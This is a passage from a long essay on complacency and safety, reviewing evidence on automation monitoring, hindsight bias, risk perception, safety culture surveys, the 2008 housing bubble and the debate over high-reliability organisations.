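To avoid circular reasoning, an investigator would have to establish how often the pilot should have looked at the instruments, then show that the pilot looked less often. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds, and a pilot with several other jobs does best by checking that gauge every 20 seconds. The pilot will miss half the faults while doing everything right. SKYbrary's entry argues that the best rate is very hard to define rigorously, so a missed signal doesn't prove complacency.

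Calling someone complacent can also do harm by blaming the wrong person. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in a passage from 2000 quoted by Aerossurance, point out that so-called complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor system design. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) repeats the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job more reliably than a person, and then ask that person to check that it is working.

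Much of this criticism is fair, but it applies less to the narrow definition of complacency, because investigators can separately examine what people believed, what the evidence supported and what people did. British rail investigators came close to this after a train nearly hit a track team near Doncaster in May 2015. The team members agreed that they had been complacent and explained how. They had walked back along the line earlier that day without asking the signaller to stop trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. Their account includes a belief, a bad reason for it and the precaution they skipped because of it. If they had said that they skipped the request because the signaller always refused, complacency would not have explained why they didn't ask.

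### Knowing how it ended

The track workers gave their account after the near miss, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this "hindsight bias" in 1975. Participants read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then used the facts in it to estimate the likelihood of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Asking people to answer as if they had not known the outcome did not remove the effect.

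An accident inquiry, like Fischhoff's second group, knows the outcome. It has to decide whether managers were more confident than their evidence allowed, but knowing about the accident makes the evidence of danger look stronger than it did at the time. Documents written before an accident, such as TEPCO's risk register, therefore deserve more weight than an investigator's opinion that the danger was obvious. Inquiries can still be right, since some managers do ignore strong evidence.

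Inquiries also study accidents and seldom the uneventful days. According to Aerossurance, the rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they had examined since 2005, more than any other factor. This is not evidence of cause unless the same attitude was less common on jobs where nothing went wrong. If investigators would have found it on 75% of those jobs too, complacent teams were no more likely to have an accident than other teams, but if they would have found it on only 25%, complacent teams were nine times as likely.

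Aerossurance itself warns that investigators may have used the category as a convenient label. The same problem affects the Titanic and the two lost space shuttles. We know much more about how confident the people responsible for them were than we do about the people responsible for ships and spacecraft that returned safely.

### Watching a machine that usually works

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the charge that concepts like complacency are unscientific. They defended situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload, and trust in automation, which is the closest of the three to complacency. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, that many experiments support them, and that they are distinct from performance. If trust is distinct from performance, researchers can measure it first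 and then test whether it predicts mistakes, rather than inferring it from the mistakes it is supposed to explain.

Raja Parasuraman had already helped run the classic experiment on complacency about automation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults. Working on a computer, each participant had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in an aircraft's tanks and watch four gauges for faults, all at the same time. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. Software corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

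For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or nine out of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Everyone heard that the software was not completely reliable, that they had to catch what it missed, and that they should focus on the other two jobs.

The researchers predicted that the two groups would at first be equally good at catching faults the software missed, and that people with unchanging software would then fall behind because they would make up their minds about it early and stop paying attention. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. People with changing software were soon catching more than 80% of the missed faults, while the other group's rate stayed low. Near the end, the researchers switched the software off without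 warning. The group with unchanging software then improved but never caught up.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the full study, which had 40 participants in two experiments. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they did it very well regardless of how the software behaved.

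These experiments show that the idea can be refuted, because the researchers made a prediction that could have failed. They also avoid hindsight and selection bias, since the researchers set the conditions and counted every fault, caught or missed. They are weaker evidence that overconfidence made people miss faults. In the 1992 version, people whose software missed seven faults out of 16 watched the gauges no better than people whose software missed two. Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation when the software missed nearly half the faults. The experiment had only 24 participants split among four arrangements, so it could have failed to detect a modest difference. But the result suggests that a steady routine dulls attention even when the routine includes many failures.

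The single-job result also fits another explanation. People with too much to do must neglect something, and these participants neglected the job they had been told to focus on least. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often a participant in such a simulation should look at each display. By this calculation, the best pattern is the same however reliable the software is. When the researchers applied the calculation to earlier data, they found that people using software whose reliability was constant and high did watch inefficiently. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

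So it is possible to set a standard for good monitoring, despite what SKYbrary's entry suggests. One of the first results went against the complacency explanation, which also shows that the explanation can be tested scientifically. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker still argues that a later model, published by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in 2010, is circular in the same way, because it explains complacency, biased attention and lost situation awareness in terms of one another.

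People who check the work of AI systems now face a similar task. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI on a given task reported thinking less critically about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The gauge experiments left out this link between what people believe and how carefully they check. But the participants were describing their own thinking, and trusting the AI on an easy task may be reasonable.

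In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the rest, so training had not made them immune to bad advice. Part of the gap may exist because good advice on all six cases raised the other doctors' scores. The results also do not show whether the doctors who were misled trusted the chatbot too much or checked carefully and could not spot the error.

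### Whether worry makes people careful

If complacency causes accidents by making people take fewer precautions, making people more worried should lead them to take more. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly with health risks. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, combined experiments in which researchers raised one group's sense of risk and compared it with a control group. The effect was 0.31 standard deviations on intentions (217 comparisons) and 0.23 on behavior (93 comparisons). An effect of 0.23 means that the average person in the worried group behaved more cautiously than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

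The effect was larger when the researchers also convinced people that the precaution works and that they could carry it out. Raising all three beliefs together had an effect of 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour. The behaviour figure means that the average person in this group acted more cautiously than about 67% of the control group. This fits the model of precaution, in which people don't take a precaution they think is useless, however worried they are.

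Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that had raised people's sense of risk. That was reasonable for studying what happens once a belief changes, but it leaves out how hard it is to change one. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) covers 18 randomised trials on vaccination, selected without this filter. Messages about risk raised people's sense of risk by only 0.16 standard deviations, and their effect on whether people got vaccinated was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. In the experiments that Sheeran and colleagues selected, the effect on vaccination was 0.33.

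The two reviews are compatible, since belief affects behaviour modestly and a leaflet barely affects belief. Parsons and colleagues also judged most of the trials to be of poor quality, and few tried to convince people that the vaccine worked. Fourteen of the 18 trials measured perceived risk without specifying whether the person would be vaccinated, and the mobile-phone questionnaires had the same ambiguity.

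It also affects surveys of earthquakes and floods, where a family that has bolted down its bookcases may feel safer as a result. But ambiguous questions probably don't fully explain why awareness so often fails to produce preparation. Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Risk Perception Paradox* (2013) and gave three other explanations. Some people know the danger but think the benefits of living in the area outweigh it, some leave protection to the authorities, and some cannot afford to do anything. None of these people is complacent, and a campaign to frighten them would not address their reasons for not preparing.

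All this evidence concerns individuals, and most of it tests whether added worry increases caution. Complacency means less worry, which need not reduce caution by the same amount. A manager's belief can also matter more than a patient's, because a patient who refuses a vaccine leaves one person unvaccinated, while a manager who turns down waterproof doors leaves a whole plant without them.

### Rounding small risks down to zero

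Some people seem to treat a small enough risk as no risk at all. A 10% chance of losing £100 and a 1% chance of losing £1,000 both cost £10 on average. In laboratory games that Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 1977, people preferred to insure against the likelier, smaller loss. Economists expect the opposite, because losing £1,000 should hurt more than ten times as much as losing £100. The researchers suggested that people do not worry about a danger until its probability crosses some threshold.

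In 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance against losses of real money. For unlikely losses, the bids fell into two clusters, with many people bidding nothing and others bidding several times the expected loss. Averaging all the bids would have hidden both groups and made people look only mildly mistaken.

The threshold in the model of precaution doesn't explain the people who bid nothing. Insurance at a fair price has no such threshold, because the premium shrinks with the risk. A person who refuses to pay £10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing £1,000 either doesn't much mind losing £1,000 or is treating 1% as zero.

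Treating a small risk as zero is more reasonable than it looks if a person faces hundreds of such risks and thinking about each one takes time. But ignored risks can add up. A company that ignores 100 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident this year, has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

These experiments support the claim that people can neglect a danger because they think it very unlikely. They also suggest that a group's average estimate is a poor guide to its complacency. If half of a board treats a meltdown as impossible and the other half is terrified of one, the company's actions will depend mostly on which half controls the budget.

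### Accidents that come from the design

In his theory of normal accidents, Perrow blames the design of a system rather than the attitudes of its staff. If he is right, the systems he classed as complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents than the rest. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that they do not. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the complex, tightly coupled class, but airlines rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest class, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents.

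Perrow saw part of this problem himself. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they failed. If so, "tight coupling" can be a label applied afterwards, just as "complacency" can. How tightly a system is coupled also seems to change over time. Roberto describes Scott Snook's study of a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook could not decide whether the operation was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it had shifted between the two.

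Design can matter a great deal even if Perrow classified industries badly, and it can affect what people believe. The joints in Challenger's boosters had a second O-ring as a backup for the first. Leveson and colleagues argue that this backup persuaded managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed, but the two rings could fail together. The managers' confidence contributed to the decision to launch, but it came from a feature of the design, so an investigator who named only a structural cause or only a psychological one would omit part of the explanation.

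### What finance managers did with their own money

Incentives are harder to rule out as an explanation, because an owner who would bear little of the loss looks the same from the outside as a complacent one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to see the same people make a choice in which they bear the whole loss themselves.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used bankers' decisions about their own homes to test whether they had foreseen the crash. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later concluded that the bankers had known house prices would collapse and carried on because of their bonuses. If so, they should have protected themselves when they bought and sold their own homes.

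The researchers took the names of mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006 and used public records to trace each person's property deals. For comparison, they did the same for two groups with no special knowledge of housing, lawyers who did not specialise in property and stock analysts who did not cover home builders. The analysts worked for similar firms to the managers and probably also had large bonuses to spend, so income alone should not explain any difference between the two groups' deals.

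A manager who saw the crash coming might have sold a home before prices fell in 2007. Because timing a market is hard and moving house is unpleasant, the researchers also looked for a weaker sign, whether managers avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006. They focused on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, because people often buy a first home when they start a family, whatever they think of prices.

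The managers instead bought more property during the boom, and their homes performed significantly worse than those of the comparison groups. The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Managers at firms whose shares later did badly also did particularly badly with their own homes. We would expect the reverse if the worst firms had been full of people who knew the truth and hid it.

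Buying a second house in Los Angeles is better evidence of belief than anything the managers said, because people don't buy houses to reassure investors. In August 2007, for example, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that it was hard to imagine losing even one dollar on the company's mortgage deals. He may have believed it, but he also had good reason to say it if he didn't.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study has gaps. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Some may have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as betting against the shares of building companies. The researchers also allow that the managers could have been mistaken without being complacent, since even somebody who made perfect use of the available information might have missed the bubble.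 In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), lawyers who specialised in property did better with their own homes than the managers did, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

The result is also compatible with bad incentives having played a part. Cheng and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans on. A lender who expects house prices to keep rising has even less reason to check, because they expect that a borrower who cannot pay could sell the house at a profit. Better incentives might have reduced the damage, but they would not have made the managers foresee the crash, since the managers already had a strong incentive to foresee it when they bought their own homes.

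### What safety surveys predict

Researchers have tried to measure attitudes across whole industries by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety. They compare the answers with accident records. This deals with the selection problem because the data also include organisations without accidents.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, summarise three reviews of such studies, published between 2006 and 2010. Correlations between safety culture and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, so better attitudes went with fewer accidents. Squaring these figures shows that attitudes could account for between 5% and 15% of the variation in accident rates. The correlations with safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour. Those who want to make a good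 impression will give flattering answers about both their attitudes and their behaviour, which can inflate the correlation.

Morrow and colleagues analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 American nuclear power sites, covering 97% of the country's plants. They compared each site's safety culture score with eleven measures of performance, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors and complaints to the regulator, in the same year and a year later. They found statistically significant relationships with several of the measures and concluded that safety culture is connected to safety performance.

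The data are unusually complete for one industry, but 63 is a small number of sites. If the true correlation with some measure is 0.25, the middle of the range that Morrow and colleagues expected, a study of this size has only about an even chance of detecting it. The study also made at least 22 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if no real relationship existed. Some of the measures are also not very independent of the survey. For example, employees who think managers ignore safety will give the plant a low score and may also complain to the regulator. And since none of these plants had a meltdown, the study could test only whether attitudes predict minor trouble. TEPCO's plants also ran for decades without a meltdown, and its yearly checks of safety culture found no decline.

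Measuring attitudes before accidents happen is a better test of cause, and the results are mixed. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, in which a group's attitudes predicted its members' motivation, which predicted how safely they behaved, which predicted accidents the following year. But attitudes did not predict the next year's accidents directly. Neal and Griffin think attitudes are too many steps removed from accidents. If each of three links has a correlation of 0.4, for instance, the correlation between the two ends may be only about 0.06, which would be hard to detect in a survey. Dov Zohar, however, found that attitudes in one factory predicted minor injuries over the next five months.

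Accidents can also change attitudes. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may decide that their managers do not care about safety, and a survey the next month would show poor attitudes at a site with a bad record. One of the three reviews, by Jeremy Beus and colleagues in 2010, found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety attitudes better than the attitudes predicted later injuries.

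These surveys are also a flawed measure of complacency. Their questions are mostly about whether managers put safety first, and hardly any are about how likely people think a disaster is. Employees who are sure their plant is safe may give it excellent marks. A very complacent plant could therefore score as well as a very careful one, which would weaken the correlation between scores and accidents even if complacency caused many of the accidents.

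Sometimes people stop taking precautions first and become confident afterwards. Roberto describes how the organisation theorist Karl Weick explained the deaths of thirteen firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana in 1949. The crew first took the blaze for a "ten o'clock fire", one they could contain by ten the next morning. Their leader told them to eat when they landed and later went off to have his own supper, and another man stopped to take photographs. Seeing this, the others concluded that the fire could not be very serious. Similarly, a manager who cancels a drill to save money may convince the staff that they never needed the drill. An inquiry that interviewed them after an accident would find complacency, even though it developed after the drill was cancelled.

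## How high-reliability organisations keep failure in mind

The organisations with the best safety records might be expected to be the most complacent, because they go the longest without an accident. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study three that seemed to be exceptions: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's (PG&E's) Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. These were the original high-reliability organisations.

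### What the Berkeley researchers saw

Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the research group she helped to found learned little from questionnaires and formal interviews, because nobody yet knew enough about such organisations to ask the right questions. The researchers therefore went to sea, and *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw, mainly on two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise.

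A carrier replaces nearly its whole crew every 40 months and half of its officers every year, so many of the people handling aircraft are new to the job. This turnover caused confusion, but the researchers concluded that it also helped to keep the ship safe, because almost everyone was teaching or learning and newcomers kept questioning the standard procedures. They thought that routine in a stable civilian workplace lets people sink into "a dangerous complacency".

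Crew members also check each other constantly. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable attached to braking engines, which the crew must set beforehand for the aircraft's weight and speed. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, it can pull off the tailhook, and if it is set for too light an aircraft, the one landing can roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings, ready to react to anything unusual. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop all flying if they see a serious danger. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

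In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason describes a similar habit that the Berkeley group saw among air traffic controllers. When one controller had unusually many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered round in silence, pointed to any danger they saw, and drifted away when the traffic eased.

By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one loss in about 83,000 landings. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody could tell from its records whether they were becoming more common.

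### Five principles

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others to reduce the findings to five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat a small error as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust a neat explanation and ask what it leaves out.
- Sensitivity to operations: they keep track of what is really happening on the deck or in the control room, whatever the plan says.
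- Commitment to resilience: they expect some errors to get through and practise containing them.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the people who know most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

Preoccupation with failure is the most direct answer to complacency. *High reliability organizations* (2019) gives the example of refinery pumps that repeatedly fail. Suppose this has happened six times this year, and a backup took over each time. A manager who counts only accidents would see six successes for the backup, while one preoccupied with failure would ask why the pumps keep failing and whether the same cause could stop the backup too. NASA's managers viewed the damaged O-rings as the first manager views the pump failures.

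A manager can follow this principle while thinking that an accident is very unlikely. It concerns which events people investigate, so in theory they can keep following it after a long safe record has left nobody afraid.

### Getting warnings from small errors

Small errors are useful as warnings because they are common. Suppose a plant has ten a year, and one in 1,000 leads to an accident, so it has an accident about once a century. If conditions get worse and errors double, staff will see about 20 in a year. At the old rate, that many would occur by chance only about once in 300 years, so managers have good reason to investigate at once. Managers who watch only for accidents will learn almost nothing, because the chance of a decade without one falls only from 90% to 82%.

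Tracking small errors works only for dangers that produce them first. TEPCO, for example, could not have learned about tsunamis by counting burst pipes. Tracking also works only if staff report what they see. If errors double but staff report half the proportion they did before, the number of reports stays the same and managers will not see the increase.

Staff are less likely to report errors if they lose out by doing so. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, cites research from the 1970s on schemes that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell but serious accidents increased, because people hid the minor incidents and nobody dealt with their causes. She suggests encouraging people to report incidents instead.

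Reason adds that managers get quick, clear news about production, while news about safety is intermittent, mostly bad and often misleading. He cites a 1983 study by Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. The best predictor of a company's group was how much its top managers cared about safety, followed by whether it had an effective system for collecting safety information. This study is better evidence for reporting systems than the visits to carriers because it included unsafe companies, although managers who care about safety may also be more likely to set up such a system.

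Managers must also act on the reports. James Reason borrows Ron Westrum's classification of how organisations respond to bad news. Some punish the person who brings it. Others dispute the observation, as TEPCO did with its tsunami engineers, or fix one fault and deny that it could exist elsewhere. The most effective organisations look for the same problem throughout their operations and are willing to reorganise to deal with it.

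The Navy was better at hearing bad news from a sailor on deck than at admitting that a whole ship had a problem. Rochlin and colleagues call it a "can-do" organisation that is visibly reluctant to say a ship is not ready. One carrier's training was cut by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise, which noticeably increased the risk to people and equipment.

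Organisations can also find warnings in rehearsals. An organisation that might not survive its first serious error can't learn by trial and error. Weick argued in 1987 that it learns instead from simulations, stories and other people's experience. A drill can also show whether a precaution works, which a safe record can't. The Board of Trade, for example, could have tested some of Sir Alfred Chalmers's doubts about extra lifeboats by holding a lifeboat drill in harbour.

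Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers already do this more rigorously through hazard analysis, in which they systematically work out how a system could become dangerous. Stories cover only what somebody has thought of, and some serious accidents happened after organisations used informal methods instead of a more complete and expensive analysis.

### Chronic unease

Reason used the term "chronic unease" for the state of mind that keeps people looking for trouble when all seems well. In a 2014 review, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod described it as discomfort and concern about whether risks are under control, and identified five components: pessimism, a tendency to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", the ability to picture what might go wrong.

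Psychologists measure pessimism and worry with questionnaires. Vigilance is harder to measure this way, because a complacent manager may sincerely claim to be vigilant. Fruhen and Flin have interviewed senior managers about how unease affects what they do. Neither questionnaires nor interviews can show that uneasy managers have fewer accidents. A manager can also worry more than the evidence supports, so permanent unease is not quite the opposite of complacency.

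In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason warned that anyone convinced that their organisation has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken. He compared a safety culture to a state of grace, which people strive for but rarely attain.

This is too strong as a claim about every organisation, because some do have good safety cultures and some of their managers presumably know it. It is more convincing as a warning about managers' evidence, since they hear least about problems where staff are afraid to report them. TEPCO's own yearly checks found nothing wrong. Even a correct judgement can go out of date, because safety cultures keep adapting to events, leaders and the mood of the workforce, as Reason notes in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998).

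Weick had a similar worry about the phrase "high-reliability organisation", which had become a marketing label. Roberts quotes his complaint that the phrase implies an organisation can "move on to other things" once it has earned the title.

### Whether the habits caused the safety

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good safety records. Leveson and colleagues object that such a sample cannot show that the habits made the organisations safe. The researchers might have found just as much cross-checking and retraining at organisations with bad records. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects organisations for their good records.

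One solution is to select organisations by the demands they face. In 1993 Rochlin proposed six criteria, including that the organisation must stay safe to be allowed to operate and that it avoids learning by trial and error. Fukushima Daiichi arguably met most of them in 2010, so anyone who used these criteria would have to explain failures as well as successes. Another solution is to score organisations on the five principles before anything serious goes wrong, then wait to see what happens. *High reliability organizations* makes this possible by treating the principles as something to evaluate in advance. Morrow and colleagues' survey of American nuclear plants came close to this, but it measured safety culture more generally.

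All three of the original organisations, or their parent bodies, have had serious failures. The Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, in the mid-1980s. A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. The Federal Aviation Administration failed to act on the near misses that preceded the 2025 collision over the Potomac.

Roberts points out that the group studied only parts of larger organisations. This is a fair defence of its work on the Navy and PG&E, since landing aircraft is a different job from navigating a ship, and running a nuclear plant is different from running a gas pipeline. The defence is weaker for air traffic control, which the group did study, although four decades had passed since then.

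In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia safety, this happened partly because two crew members did not question their captain as their jobs required. The newsletter also says the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. But if an organisation stops being highly reliable as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory of high-reliability organisations. Dekker and Hollnagel raised the same objection to complacency as an explanation for accidents.

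Leveson claims that organisations that follow the principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the official reports on two explosions involving BP, at the Texas City oil refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. However, she does not show how closely BP followed the principles, so defenders of the principles could reply that the company only talked about them. To settle this, researchers would need to define "following the principles" in a way they could check before an accident.

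Dulac and colleagues argue that almost every organisation would pass Roberts's test for high reliability. In 1990 she suggested counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. But an accident is possible at every second of a dangerous activity. By January 1986 the space shuttle had survived 24 opportunities to fail if we count flights, but millions if we count seconds.

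Dulac and colleagues prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over the same length of time. They say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities. Landing on a moving ship is unusually difficult, so the high rate does not prove that the crews are careless. To judge what the crews' habits achieve, researchers would need to know the accident rate of crews who do the same job without those habits.

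### Luck and nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). None had ever detonated by accident, so the organisations in charge of them looked highly reliable, but Sagan found a long series of near-disasters in their history.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

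The alarm was a safety device, so the incident supports Perrow's view that adding safeguards to a complex system can create new ways for it to fail. But Leveson and colleagues note that people can read Sagan's cases as proof either that the country was lucky or that its defences were good enough to catch the mistakes.

The absence of a detonation is only weak evidence for choosing between these readings. Suppose there were 12 serious incidents. If each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a detonation, the chance of no detonation in all 12 was 28%. If each had a one-in-100 chance, it was 89%. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should now think the one-in-100 risk about three times as likely as the other, which is too small a difference to justify feeling safe. The details of each incident are more informative, such as how many further safeguards would have had to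 fail after the pilots took off.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson's main objection to the theory is that it equates reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable components can still be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a sign of landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. Nothing had broken, so a spare leg or a second copy of the software would not have helped.

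Her 2026 paper adds a case from a hospital, where a nurse reliably followed a practice that was no longer safe. The nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery because similar patients had not needed it. This operation was a new kind that required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, and the usual conversation with the doctor before surgery did not cover it. Everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the drug.

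The omission happened three times before investigators identified these causes. A hospital preoccupied with failure would have investigated the first case thoroughly, so the example also supports the principle Leveson criticises.

She and the Berkeley researchers disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. The 2026 paper states that most major accidents result from the overconfidence that usually follows success, citing her earlier work but giving no figures. But she does not think front-line staff should be responsible for anticipating accidents. She would have safety specialists work with them and, where possible, remove the hazard from the design. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube for food or oxygen to the wrong line. Using connectors that do not fit each other makes this mistake impossible, while training may make it rarer.

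Such connectors protect patients whether the nurse is complacent or careful, so the nurse's beliefs matter less. But managers still have to decide to buy them when universal connectors are cheaper, so safety still depends on the managers' beliefs about the risk.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt that an aircraft carrier's habits would work elsewhere. A sailor can safely stop a landing because the aircraft can usually fly round and try again. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences, but a company with customers waiting cannot stop work so easily.

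Carrier crews also understand their equipment unusually well. The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components, and NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly despite unresolved problems. Preoccupation with failure is less helpful there, because engineers who already know of thousands of problems need a way to decide which to fix first.

Rochlin and colleagues would dispute part of this, because they describe carriers as working in an extreme and unstable environment, with new crews and increasingly complex aircraft. Dulac and colleagues reply that the technology itself has changed slowly. But they agree that carriers have a very strong safety culture, and that other organisations can and should copy many parts of it.

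### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospitals have deliberately adopted such practices, so their results before and after can be compared. National trends are discouraging. *From HRO to HRE* (2026) reports that progress on patient safety has stagnated except on some key measures. Leveson says the same of American healthcare, where government agencies especially have promoted high-reliability ideas. She cites a 2014 government report that attributes the significant improvements to changes in the whole system, such as new payment incentives and better sharing of information. But national trends include hospitals that adopted the slogans without changing their habits, so they can't show what the practices do where staff use them.

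Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff to prevent errors, strengthened its safety management and investigated the causes of harm more thoroughly. Stephen Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that serious safety events there fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. So large a fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group and the hospital changed many things at once. The study therefore can't separate the effect of thinking about failure from that of better procedures, or from improvements that would have happened anyway. A stronger test would introduce the programme at different hospitals in a random order and compare those that had started with those still waiting.

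## The logic of assuming that it could happen

A hospital or an aircraft carrier needs years to build habits that keep people alert to failure. Telling people to assume that an accident could happen is much easier. On 23 July 2012 Yotaro Hatamura, the engineer who chaired the Japanese government's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, stated this premise to reporters: "Phenomena that are considered impossible also occur." In his *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura* (2012), he credits the point to foreign experts, especially André-Claude Lacoste of France. His example was a long blackout, which the Nuclear Safety Commission had decided that plants need not consider.

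As a remark about the past, this is plainly true. It is less clear how it guards against the next accident, because "assume it could happen" can mean at least four things:

- The accident is possible.
- The accident is likely enough to justify precautions.
- Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the accident happens, and work out what follows.
- Accept the accident as a basis for action, whether or not you believe in it.

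It is easy to shift between meanings of "could" partway through an argument, which can make a faulty argument seem sound. Suppose an engineer argues that a flood could happen, that if it could happen the plant needs a backup, and that the plant therefore needs a backup. The first premise is hard to deny if "could" means only that a flood is possible, but then the second is false, because nobody needs a backup for everything that is possible. If "could" means that a flood is likely enough to matter, the second premise is reasonable, but the first needs evidence.

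### Possible accidents and likely ones

A manager can agree that a meteorite might hit the control room and still spend nothing on protection against it, if the danger is below the spending threshold. Admitting that the danger exists, in line with Cromwell's rule, at least allows later evidence to change the manager's mind.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that if an action might end humanity, or destroy what makes people human, we should treat that possibility as a certainty when we decide what to do. He thought science would never be able to predict all the distant effects of new technology, so people must also use their imagination and fear.

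The economist Olivier Godard replies, in his half of Godard and Lagadec's *Crises et précaution* (2003), that nobody could use this rule to make a choice. To apply it, people must separate the actions that might end humanity from those that can't. But if scientists cannot trace distant effects, nobody can be certain that any action is safe. The rule then forbids everything, so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

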